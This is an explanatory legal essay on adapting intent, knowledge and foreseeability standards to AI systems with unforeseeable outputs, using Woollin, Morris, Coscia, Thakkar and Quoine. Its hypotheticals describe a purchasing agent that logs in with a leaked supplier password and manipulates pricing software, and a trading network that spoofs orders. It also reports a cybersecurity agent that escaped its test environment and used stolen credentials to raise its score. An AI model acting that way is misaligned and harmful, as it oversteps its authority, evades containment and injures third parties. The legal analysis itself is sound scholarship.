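# Can the legal standard of intent be adapted for AI systems whose outputs users cannot foresee?

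## What does the law mean by intent, and when does liability depend on it?

Intent is one of several mental states on which legal liability can depend. In law, a person intends a result when they act to bring it about or, under many rules, when they are practically certain that it will follow. For most crimes, prosecutors have to prove intent or a less demanding mental state, such as knowledge or recklessness. People who sue for fraud have to prove something similar, as do some who sue for defamation or discrimination. These rules developed around human conduct, but artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write text, place trades and operate other computers on people's behalf, and they sometimes cause harm that nobody wanted and nobody predicted in that form.

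### The ladder of mental states

Lawyers call the mental part of an offence *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". The usual American framework for it comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted in 1962. The Code has no legal force of its own, but state legislatures copy from it. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022), its scheme of mental states has influenced American criminal law more than any other part of the Code. New Hampshire's legislature, for example, followed the wording closely in its *General Requirements of Culpability*.

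The scheme has four levels, of which purpose is the highest. A person acts with purpose when causing the result is their "conscious object". In *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four of the nine Supreme Court justices, gave the example of a driver who steers straight at a neighbour he hates because he wants to hit him. The next level is knowledge. A person knowingly causes a result when they are aware that it is practically certain to follow from their conduct. Kagan's example was a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his way and drives on, even though he would prefer a clear road.

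Below that is recklessness. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, departing grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in the same case, gave the example of someone who drives through a neighbourhood at 80 miles per hour and runs over a child. That driver neither wants nor expects the collision, but knows the danger and takes the risk anyway. A negligent driver doesn't notice the danger, like someone who reverses at speed across the path outside a school without looking or thinking that a child might be there. Negligence under the Code still requires a gross lapse. In civil cases, it means only a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, and this is the meaning that applies to most claims for compensation.

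Strict liability requires neither a mental state nor carelessness. In New Hampshire, a person can be guilty of a "violation", the least serious grade of offence, without acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Speeding tickets typically work this way. A driver doing 40 is liable even if a faulty speedometer led them to believe they were doing 30.

The length of a prison sentence can depend on which mental state the law assigns to a crime. Charles Borden pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon, an offense for which three earlier "violent felonies" would turn a maximum of ten years in prison into a minimum of fifteen. Five justices held, for two different reasons, that one of his three earlier crimes, a reckless assault, did not count. Justice Kagan took her definitions of the mental states from the Model Penal Code, according to the American Law Institute's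 *US Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021).

Under the Code, if a statute names no mental state, recklessness is enough and negligence is not. Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. The Code uses "intentionally" to mean only "purposely", but *Mental States* (2021), a set of model jury instructions from the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, also counts practical certainty as intent, so there the word covers both purpose and knowledge.

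### Intending a result without wanting it

English lawyers call the wider meaning oblique intent. A person can intend a result they did not want, provided they foresaw it as virtually certain. The leading case is *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. A father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that the father had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him.

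The Lords quashed the conviction and substituted manslaughter. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, held that the required level of foresight was virtual certainty, and that referring to "substantial risk" had blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter. He accepted that, under this test, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may not be a murderer, because the terrorist may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain, though manslaughter can also bring a life sentence. He also declined to assume that "intent" has the same meaning throughout the criminal law.

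Certainty only matters, though, when the person did not want the result. Someone who wants a result intends it, however unlikely it is. Oxford University Press's *Guidance on answering questions in the book*, a companion to a criminal-law textbook, gives two examples. In the first, Peter uses an oil to try to kill Olive. He does not think it will work, and she dies only because she is allergic to it, but he still intended to kill her. In the second, Bob sets fire to Peter's house to frighten him, and Peter dies. Bob probably did not intend to kill, even though a house fire is much more likely to kill someone than the oil was.

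Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, defines intent in much the same two ways. Under section 1 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, reprinted in a torts casebook published by CALI, a person intends a consequence if they act with the purpose of producing it or act "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result". H2O's *Liability for Intentionally Inflicted Harm* includes the standard illustration, a case about a small boy named Brian who moved a chair before a woman sat down. Everyone agreed that he had moved it deliberately, but they disputed whether he had known, to a substantial certainty, that she would try to sit where it had been.

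### Which part of the rule, and what proof

Brian's case also shows that intent is always about something in particular. Lawyers break a rule into elements, which the Code sorts into conduct, surrounding circumstances and results. Receiving stolen goods, for example, combines conduct (taking the goods) with a circumstance (somebody stole them). Murder also requires a result, the victim's death. A rule may require intent for one element and a weaker mental state, or none, for another. The Third Circuit tells its trial judges to determine for each offence whether the mental state applies to all the elements or only some. If a statute names a mental state without distinguishing among the elements, the Code by default applies it to every material one.

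So the law may require a person to have intended an act but not its consequences. Most intentional torts work this way. A claimant who sues for battery must show that the defendant intended the contact, but need not show intent to cause the resulting bruise, and the CALI casebook warns that it is a legal error to require more. (False imprisonment is an exception, since the defendant must intend to confine.) In English law, an intent to cause really serious injury is also enough for murder, even if the killer never meant anyone to die. Someone who deliberately switches on an AI system has intended that act, whatever the system goes on to do, and under some rules that may be all the intent a claimant needs to prove.

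Intent is also distinct from motive, which is the reason a person wanted the result. Under the Third Circuit's instructions, motive by itself, good or bad, does not establish innocence or guilt.

Intent is proved indirectly because, as judges in the Third Circuit tell jurors, "one cannot read another person's mind". Jurors look at what the defendant said, did and failed to do. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) lists as evidence the e-mails, letters and memos that people leave behind, and adds that lawyers can cross-examine a human being. Jurors may also infer intent from consequences. If an ordinary person in the defendant's position would have realised that a result would follow, jurors may, but need not, find that the defendant realised it too and intended it.

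English law went further in 1960, when the House of Lords ruled that a driver who had killed a policeman clinging to his car had foreseen, as a matter of law, whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Critics attacked the ruling, and Parliament reversed it in section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. A jury must now decide from all the evidence what the defendant actually intended or foresaw, and it is not required to infer intent from the natural and probable consequences of an act. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, give a looser account of tort law, writing that the law presumes people who injure others to have intended the consequences. The Restatement comment they cite covers only consequences that the actor knows to be certain or substantially certain.

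### Three jobs of foreseeability

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated that kind of harm, even if not its exact form. Foreseeability comes up at three different points in a case, and they are easy to confuse.

One use is the inference just described. What a reasonable person would have foreseen is evidence of what the defendant foresaw, and so of what they intended. It is only evidence, so the inference fails if the jurors believe that the defendant did not foresee the result.

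In a negligence claim, by contrast, defendants can be liable for harm they did not foresee, because carelessness is defined partly by what a reasonable person would have foreseen. *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) traces the modern American test to a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under that formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. If a $100 guard on a machine would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $50,000 injury, the expected loss is $500, so a reasonable person would fit the guard. The Restatement's drafters changed P and L to the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm. Jurors should therefore judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it beforehand, not with hindsight. Not knowing how probable an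 injury was is not always an excuse, because reasonable care sometimes includes finding out.

A careless person is not liable for every injury the carelessness causes. In the classic example, a father hands his child a loaded gun, and the child drops it on somebody's foot. The father was negligent and his act led to the injury, but the claim fails because the act was negligent due to the danger of a shot, and an unloaded gun would have hurt just as much. Courts often describe this limit as foreseeability. Zipursky points out that this is not quite accurate, since anybody can foresee that a child might drop something heavy. The Restatement instead compares the injury with the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Both tests are meant to exclude liability for freak results, which the Supreme Court called "mere fortuity" in a 2014 passage that appears in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*.

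Whether a harm counts as foreseeable then depends largely on how it is described. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an AI system that controls the devices in a house and turns on the electric stove while the resident is asleep, setting fire to something nearby. It is easy to foresee that a system with control of a stove may start a fire, but not the particular chain of computations that led to the command that night. Abungu expects claimants to argue at the general level and defendants at the particular one, and wants courts to favour the general. He also notes that judges in some states use foreseeability at an earlier step, to decide whether the defendant owed the victim any duty of care. The Restatement's drafters rejected this practice because it takes the question away from the jury.

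### Where a mental state matters, and whose

Most crimes require proof of a mental state. Civil claims vary. Fraud requires an intent to deceive or something close to it, and some market-manipulation claims require a purpose of influencing prices. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, while a private person may need to show only carelessness. Equal protection claims under the Constitution require discriminatory intent, but some employment discrimination claims require only a discriminatory effect. In copyright, as Ayres and Balkin explain, a person can infringe without meaning to, but a "willful" infringer may owe up to $150,000 per work. The Constitution also limits legislators' power to impose liability for speech without requiring a mental state.

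Ordinary negligence claims and most breach of contract claims do not depend on intent. Strict products liability does not either. Under section 402A of the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, the seller of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, no matter how careful the seller was. According to the tort scholar Mark Geistfeld, lawyers widely assume that its drafters had manufacturing defects in mind, so the rule fits software awkwardly.

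When liability depends on a mental state, someone must have had it, and with AI there are usually several candidates. The developer builds the system, the deployer puts it into use, and the user gives it a task. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without anyone approving each step. Abungu describes a hospital that relies on one to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The company that made the agent is the developer, the hospital is the deployer, and a clerk who asked for next week's schedule would be the user. More companies may be involved if one trains a general model, another adjusts it for a special purpose, and a third sells access to it. A single firm may also do all of this.

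None of these parties can predict a trained model's next output from its code or from the instructions they gave it. In an ordinary program, a programmer writes out the steps, and a patient reader can follow them. A trained model's code mostly does arithmetic with a very large set of numbers, often billions. An automatic process, rather than a person, set those numbers by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fitted an enormous body of examples. What the model will do with a new request depends on all of them together. The request itself leaves a lot unsaid, and many systems pick each word partly by chance, so the same request can bring different answers. Developers can test a model across many requests and might find that it gets two answers in a hundred wrong, but this doesn't tell them which answer will be wrong next. Bathaee regards this opacity as a property of the technology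 that regulators may be unable to remove, and expects it to defeat most tests of intent. Abungu attributes it to developers' choice to put accuracy and efficiency ahead of interpretability.

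## Why does an unforeseeable output cause trouble for a test of intent?

With ordinary software, a court can often infer a person's purpose from the program. Bathaee gives the example of Michael Coscia, a commodities trader and the first person an American court convicted of spoofing with a high-speed trading program. Spoofing means trying to move the price by placing orders that one plans to cancel. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market. The program followed its instructions, so those instructions showed what Coscia wanted.

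Bathaee then imagines a trader who uses a neural network instead. The trader gives it share prices, news feeds, a Twitter account and a single goal of making a profit. Within months it is making money. It places orders and withdraws many of them, and it retweets news stories before and after it trades, though its designer can't tell what the retweets contribute. Then a share it often trades crashes, and it profits. Investors sue over the phantom orders and the false stories it retweeted. The designer replies that he asked only for profits and that the retweeting surprised him.

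If he is telling the truth, a claim that requires intent probably fails. His instruction was lawful and left the means open. The code contains no line about spoofing, so no programmer can testify to writing one. The result isn't evidence of what he expected, because he couldn't have predicted it. He may have been careless not to forbid manipulation, but being careless is different from acting with the purpose of influencing prices. One federal court has held that even knowing one's trades might move prices is not enough for a private claim over commodities trading.

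Rules that depend on a person's reasons have a similar problem. Under American securities law, a company is not liable for a sincere opinion merely because it proves wrong. A bank that uses an opaque model to value houses can sincerely believe the valuations, and an investor who suspects that the model ignored floor area may be unable to prove it. Other rules, such as the one for equal protection claims, require evidence of intent at the start of a case. A judge who follows sentencing software trained on biased decisions does not mean to discriminate, so a court may dismiss a defendant's challenge before any expert has examined the software.

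Bathaee argues that tests of causation fail too. Some require a link between the defendant's conduct and the claimant's loss. An investor who sues a company for lying, for example, must usually show that the lie influenced the purchase. If the investor's own AI chose the shares, nobody can cross-examine it about why. With a "weak" black box, experts can vary the inputs and roughly rank them by their effect on the output, if someone saved a copy of the system from the time. They can't do this with a "strong" one. Negligence law limits liability to foreseeable kinds of harm, and Bathaee reasons that if a system's creator cannot foresee its effects, no reasonable person could. This last step is the weakest, because a person can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the output that causes it.

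### A sliding scale

Bathaee proposes keeping the tests of intent and causation but varying them according to how transparent the system is and how closely people supervise it.

| | Transparent system | Opaque system |
|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | The usual tests of intent and causation apply. | Relying on a system one does not understand counts as evidence of intent and of what one could foresee. |
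| **Less supervision** | The tests relax. The creator or user answers for carelessness, as an employer does for careless hiring, training or supervision. | Liability is broad. The creator or user bears the risks that come from the opacity. |

Under Bathaee's proposal, when a system acts on its own, a claimant could rely on evidence of negligence where the law now requires specific intent. If a rule requires reasons, the defendant would have to justify what the opaque system did, and its past accuracy alone would not be enough. For causation, a court would ask whether the harm was a foreseeable consequence of letting an opaque system run unsupervised, which Bathaee calls a question of "conceivability". In the most dangerous settings, such as medical procedures and tightly connected markets, the creator or user would be liable regardless of fault. He accepts that these changes would require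 revising a wide range of laws.

But he rejects strict liability as a general rule. He argues that it makes sense when a manufacturer can anticipate injuries and then either redesign the product or insure against them. The designer of an ordinary product has data on how often it hurts people and how badly, but the designer of an opaque AI system may not. Large companies could pay unpredictable damages, while new ones might stay out of the market. The point about insurance is the least convincing, because an insurer doesn't have to predict each accident if it knows how often claims arise and what they cost. For a new system, however, even those figures may be missing.

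### The purchasing agent and the leaked password

Suppose a small furniture maker licenses a purchasing agent from a software company. The furniture maker's buyer types one instruction, asking the agent to get their timber supplier's best price on 200 oak boards. The agent searches the web, finds the supplier's password in a leaked list, logs into the supplier's account and reads the lowest price the supplier has given anyone. The agent then asks for that price and gets it. Nobody told the agent to do this or knew about the list. The buyer is the user, the furniture maker is the deployer and the software company is the developer.

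Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, list price negotiation with suppliers among the jobs that agents now do. The user has most of the control when setting the goal and limits, but most of it shifts to the system during execution, when the system chooses steps partly by chance and each step changes the options for the next. The system also adapts to feedback, so if the user had praised earlier discounts, the agent might push harder this time without being told to. Mukherjee and Chang argue that courts can usually assign responsibility if either the user controls the output or the developer can foresee the uses and harms, but an agent can undermine both conditions at once.

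A claim based on purpose fails against all three parties. The buyer wanted cheap boards and the two companies wanted a useful product, but none of them was trying to break into the account. A claim based on knowledge fails against the buyer and the furniture maker, who had no idea the break-in would happen. The result for the software company is less obvious. If its agents make ten million purchases a year and one in a million involves a break-in, a company that knows this rate can be practically certain of about ten break-ins a year, though not of this one. But a comment in the Restatement (Third) of Torts limits the knowledge test to harm to a particular victim or to someone in a small group in one area. Without that limit, every car manufacturer would count as intending road deaths, because it knows that some will involve its cars.

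Recklessness depends on what each party had noticed. If the furniture maker's manager had seen the agent try other people's passwords and left it running, a claim against the firm could survive. A claim against the software company could also survive if its testers had reported the behaviour and its managers had released the agent without a block. Jurors would still have to find that the risk and the lapse were serious enough. The claim against the buyer fails unless the buyer had seen similar warnings, and all the claims fail if nobody had seen any.

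A negligence claim is easier to sustain because it doesn't require anyone to have noticed anything. The buyer made an ordinary request, which is hard to call careless. The furniture maker may have been careless if it gave the agent free use of the web and never checked what it did. The software company may have been careless if it left out a cheap precaution, such as restricting the agent to passwords that its customer had supplied. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a standard of care for developers that includes spending caps, previews, approval for risky steps and detailed logs. A user who had a real chance to review those steps and knowingly chose autonomous mode might then bear more of the fault. The supplier could still lose, because many American courts refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss. Proof of carelessness also doesn't help a prosecutor who has to prove a knowing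 or intentional break-in.

The supplier can't easily solve this by treating the agent as an employee. Employers answer for many of their employees' wrongs, including some deliberate ones, but Mukherjee and Chang point out that American agency law describes a relationship between two persons, and an AI agent is not a person. They warn of an "enterprise responsibility gap", in which an organisation profits from a system's conduct and escapes liability for the harm. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of separating human from machine contributions. In the purchasing example, though, a good log would record the buyer's instruction and the minute the agent used the password. The cause would be fairly clear, but the supplier would still lack a person with the required mental state.

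Criminal law has the same difficulty. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an agent that receives a lawful goal, goes beyond its instructions and hires people online to carry out parts of a crime. The user did not ask for a crime, the developer did not predict one, and the hired people may not know that they are taking part in one. The law may also blame the person closest to the harm. After an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Investigators later criticised its safety procedures, but the safety driver was held responsible. Mukherjee and Chang call such a person a "moral crumple zone", a term from Madeleine Elish. In the purchasing example, that person would be the buyer.

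### Human choices behind the output

Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, argues that describing AI as "autonomous" or "unpredictable" hides the choices of the people who build and use it. She borrows a machine-learning researcher's example of a self-driving car that leaves the road. The car applied a fixed calculation to its inputs, and people chose the type of model, the training data and the learning method behind that calculation. Kim therefore prefers to call the harm "AI-mediated", since in her view people still have control, though many of them now share it. Courts already have ways to assign liability when causes are spread across many parties, such as making each defendant pay in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the loss.

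Negligence law can plausibly cope with the purchasing agent, because people decided to give it open access to the web and left out the restriction on passwords. Intent is harder to establish, because several careless decisions by different people do not add up to one person's purpose of entering an account. Courts can sometimes combine what different people within a single company knew. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a 1987 ruling that approved a jury instruction to do this, on the ground that corporations divide knowledge among their staff. But that would not combine the furniture maker's knowledge with the software company's.

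Kim also wrote that a machine-learning system cannot violate constraints and instructions. That is true of her example, the mathematical function used in training, but a system can now break a rule written in English or get past a barrier around a test. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a cybersecurity agent that broke out of its test environment and used stolen credentials to enter an unconnected company's systems. The agent was trying to raise its score, and its operators had switched off its safety classifiers to measure its raw ability. The surviving record covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

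Hilbert nevertheless goes further than Kim and finds human intent at every stage. People chose what the system should optimise, selected the data, deployed the system and typed the request. These acts are all intentional, but legal intent depends on what in particular a person intended, and choosing profit as a goal is different from intending fraud. Hilbert accepts that people rarely intend the harmful output. He would grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the result was, and he concludes that everyone involved owes a duty of care, which leads back towards negligence.

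### A new output in a familiar category

Invented legal citations show that a type of output can be foreseeable even when the specific output is not. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief that cited six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. They could not have known that it would invent a case called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. But any lawyer can now foresee that a chatbot may invent a case. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases often pleaded ignorance of this risk. Since 2024, guidance from the American Bar Association and several states has made that excuse much harder to use.

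Restrepo and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that fabrication is foreseeable. In their simplified model of one part of a language model, the output changes from sound legal analysis to an invented case after six correct steps. They assigned the starting numbers themselves and allowed only four types of content, so a lawyer can't use the model to predict when a real chatbot will fail. It illustrates how a run of good answers could encourage someone to stop checking, but the repeated scandals are better evidence of foreseeability.

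Knowing the category helps a claimant prove negligence, and it may help with recklessness if the defendant was aware of a substantial risk. It does not establish purpose or knowledge. According to Restrepo and colleagues, the judge in *Mata* punished the lawyers for choosing not to learn the truth and for vouching for the cases even after the court had questioned them, not for using ChatGPT. In *United States v. Cohen*, which also involved non-existent cases, the judge did not find bad faith and imposed no sanctions.

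The argument from categories is harder to apply when an agent does something of a new kind. Suppose the purchasing agent uses no password but discovers that the supplier's pricing software cuts prices when customers abandon their online baskets. It fills and abandons 5,000 baskets, the price falls for everyone, and the supplier loses a week's profit. A court might call this foreseeable if the category is "manipulating another company's software", but probably not if it is "abandoning baskets to lower a price". A very broad category, such as "using any available means to reach the goal", would cover every possible harm.

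A court could limit the choice to precautions that the known risks already required. A ban on using other people's passwords would not have protected the baskets, but a cap on web requests would have. However, a reasonable firm might have set that cap only to avoid overloading websites. A fall in prices is a different kind of harm from an overloaded website, just as a foot bruised by a dropped gun is different from a gunshot wound, so the claim could well fail.

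The defence gets weaker as more people learn of the risk. Krook would hold users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and each widely reported incident can make another risk common knowledge. After the break-in Hilbert describes, a developer could hardly call the use of stolen credentials unheard of. The first victims of each new kind of behaviour may still go uncompensated, and new systems can keep producing new kinds. Bathaee's test of conceivability would help these victims, because anyone can conceive of an opaque, unsupervised agent doing some sort of damage. But almost any harm would pass that test, which makes the test hard to distinguish from the strict liability he rejects.

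### An advantage in knowing less

Tests that depend on awareness can also reward ignorance, by making a careful developer easier to sue than a less careful one. Suppose two developers have the same purchasing agent. One runs 10,000 simulated purchases, finds that the agent uses a stranger's password in 12 of them, reduces the number to two and releases the product. The other releases it without running any tests. When both agents later break into accounts, the first developer's report is evidence of recklessness against it, while the second can say that it did not know about the problem.

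The law partly limits the advantage of ignorance. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, though they generally require proof that the defendant already suspected the truth. Negligence reverses the incentive because reasonable care may include testing, which is one attraction of the duty of care that Ayres and Balkin favour. *Operational Agency* would also stop a developer from claiming ignorance of a risk identified in its own system's logs, just as a drug company cannot call a side effect unforeseeable when its clinical data predicted it.

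That rule is sensible, but a developer could escape it by keeping no logs, so it needs a duty to keep them like the one in *Acting with AI*. *Operational Agency* goes further and would treat developers as knowing the risks reflected in their training data. For a model trained on much of the written record, that could include almost every danger anyone has described, even if no one at the company had thought of it. Bathaee's sliding scale discourages ignorance in another way, by imposing broader liability on those who leave an opaque system unsupervised. A developer could reduce its exposure by making the system more transparent, if that is technically possible, or by having people watch it more closely, which would require some of the labour the agent was meant to save.

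## Whose mind did courts examine when ordinary software did something unexpected?

Judges applied rules about mental states to computer programs long before large AI models existed. They usually looked for a person who had written or ordered the program's instructions and considered what that person had wanted or known. How well this worked depended on which element of the rule required a mental state and on who had decided what the program would do.

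### A worm that copied itself too often

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that spreads between computers by copying itself, onto the early internet. He wanted to expose weak security, and he meant the worm to spread widely while using too little computing time for anyone to notice. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, wrote that the worm could enter a computer through bugs in two common programs, through a feature that let trusted users move between machines, or by guessing passwords.

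Too many copies on one computer would slow it down and eventually crash it, so the worm checked for an existing copy before installing another. Morris worried that other programmers would set their computers to return a false "yes", so he made the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". One surplus copy would do little harm, but a computer that returned "yes" 700 times would gain a hundred, each able to send out checks of its own. Shutting a computer down killed the worm, and Morris expected this to stop the copies from building up. But he badly underestimated the number of checks. Machines crashed or froze at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the clogged network delayed the message until it was too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000.

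Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. The provision then in force applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation, thereby damages information or prevents its authorised use, and causes a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. The judges disagreed, because the 1984 version of the law had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but in 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and put it only before the access. The Senate committee had also wanted to protect people who access somebody else's files by accident, which suggests that "intentionally" was meant to apply to the access.

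Morris replied, reasonably, that other parts of the Act name a mental state twice because they use two different ones, so a single word at the beginning could govern everything after it. The judges answered that the 1984 version had repeated the same word, so Congress was willing to do that when it wanted both elements covered. They upheld the conviction. Morris's sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

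His miscalculation therefore did not affect his guilt. He had built the worm to break into computers, and the provision required no other intent. Under the 1984 wording, prosecutors would have had to prove he knew the worm would stop people from using their computers, and his attempt to limit the copies would have been good evidence that he didn't. Congress has since rewritten the provision, which now grades some offences by the defendant's mental state about the damage. The ruling helps less with the purchasing agent that logged into a supplier's account, because nobody intended even the access.

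### Reading a trader's purpose from his software

Michael Coscia's trading programs, unlike the worm, did what their owner wanted. The dispute was about what he intended when they placed orders, because the American ban on spoofing requires an "intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". European rules on market manipulation, by contrast, can apply without proof of intent.

*USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals decision from the Seventh Circuit, describes one round of Coscia's trading in copper futures. He first offered to sell five contracts at 32,755, a little above the market price. He then placed large buy orders at 32,740, 32,745 and 32,750, which made demand appear to be rising, and the five contracts sold. To buy five back more cheaply, he bid 32,750 and placed sell orders for 184 contracts at 32,770 and then 32,765. The price fell, the small bid went through,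 and his software cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. The gain per contract was tiny, but the software repeated the process tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks, and Coscia made $1.4 million.

Coscia argued that he was no different from other high-frequency traders, who cancel 98% of their orders. The judges replied that the crime depends on the trader's plan when placing the order. A trader may lawfully place an order that cancels itself under some condition, because the trader still wants the deal if that condition doesn't arise. They concluded that Coscia had never wanted anyone to accept his large orders.

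The evidence of Coscia's intent came partly from the software's design. It cancelled a large order after a set time, usually milliseconds, when someone filled part of it, or when the small order on the other side was complete. Park, the programmer, testified that he had designed it to keep the large orders from going through. The trading record was consistent with his account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% for other high-frequency traders. When regulators asked why only the large orders had these protections, Coscia said "[t]hat's just how it was programmed". The judges accepted that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but held that a jury could easily infer intent from the evidence as a whole. They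 upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence.

### The programmer who built the tool

Prosecutors had less success against Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer who had placed no trades. His company, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote custom software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader known for his part in the 2010 "flash crash". Sarao paid $24,200 for the software and made more than $1 million by spoofing with it, according to Perkins Coie's *Novel Spoofing Case Against Software Developer Ends in Mistrial* (2019). Sarao pleaded guilty and testified at Thakkar's trial.

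A spoofer's main risk is that somebody will accept the fake order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) explains that Sarao's software had a "Back-of-Book" function to prevent this. The exchange matched orders at the same price first-come, first-served, and increasing an order's size sent it to the back of the queue. When enough other orders had arrived, the function cut Sarao's order by one contract and then added the contract back, which sent the order to the back again. If someone still traded with part of it, the function cancelled the rest.

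Coscia's software also withdrew a large order once part of it had been filled. That feature was evidence of Coscia's purpose because he had asked for it. Thakkar had supplied such a feature at a customer's request, so prosecutors had to prove that he knew what the customer would do with it. He said that traders could use the software lawfully, to place a type of order that some exchanges didn't offer. His lawyer compared him to someone who sells a mobile phone that the buyer later uses in a drug deal. Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions* calls this analogy perhaps too simple.

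The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy midway through the trial because prosecutors had not shown that he and Sarao had agreed to spoof. The judge also refused to tell jurors that they could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and called the remaining charge of aiding and abetting a "thin case". The jurors split ten to two in favour of acquittal. Two weeks after the mistrial, the government asked the judge to dismiss the indictment, and he did, as Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports.

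A civil case over the same software ended differently in 2020, when Edge accepted a court order which found that it had known of Sarao's plan. Edge's staff had watched him place practice orders in a simulation, and their written specification recorded that he "doesn't want to be hit", meaning that he didn't want anyone to trade with these orders. Edge had to pay $72,600. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020) called it a "case of first impression" on whether a company could be liable for aiding a spoofer in this way. The case is weak authority because it ended in a settlement, in which Edge neither admitted nor denied the findings and the CFTC agreed to drop its claims against Thakkar himself.

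The code alone could not show what Thakkar knew. The best evidence came from Edge's dealings with one customer over one custom product. A company that sells a general AI model to millions of people has no such dealings with most of them, so a prosecutor would usually have even less evidence.

### Ten bitcoin for one ether

In Singapore, the question of whose knowledge counted arose from trades that nobody at either firm knew about until afterwards. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its principal market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other traders had someone to deal with. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own market-making program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and the existing orders ran down. Using the few orders left on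 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and it automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, an English trading firm. Maxime Boonen, one of its directors, had designed almost all of its trading software. The software based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange and couldn't run without any, so Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold some 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

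Quoine's main defence was mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Quoine said that its customers had believed they were paying close to the market price, and that Boonen knew or should have known this.

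In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer, Boonen. They stressed that the software was deterministic, so the same input would always produce the same output, and they therefore worked backwards from the output to what Boonen had known when he wrote the program. They would also count anything that he, or anyone running the program, had learned before the contracts came into being. If such later knowledge didn't count, a trader could discover that a customer's system had gone wrong and leave the program running to profit from it.

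Commentators had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake nobody has made yet. The majority answered that programmers need not be "prophets", because the law is concerned with the type of mistake and not its details. It would be enough if Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and had written the program to take advantage of that. Negligence law similarly describes a harm by its kind. But the requirement that only a mistaken person would ever accept is hard to meet, since a programmer who can imagine one honest reason for such a trade may fall outside it.

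Boonen did escape. The trial judge had found that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. He had lowered it twice, from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. There was also no evidence that he had heard of Quoine's problems before the trades. The majority said he would have had to foresee a "perfect storm". It counted in his favour that he had not thought hard about the possibility, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants programmers to think ahead.

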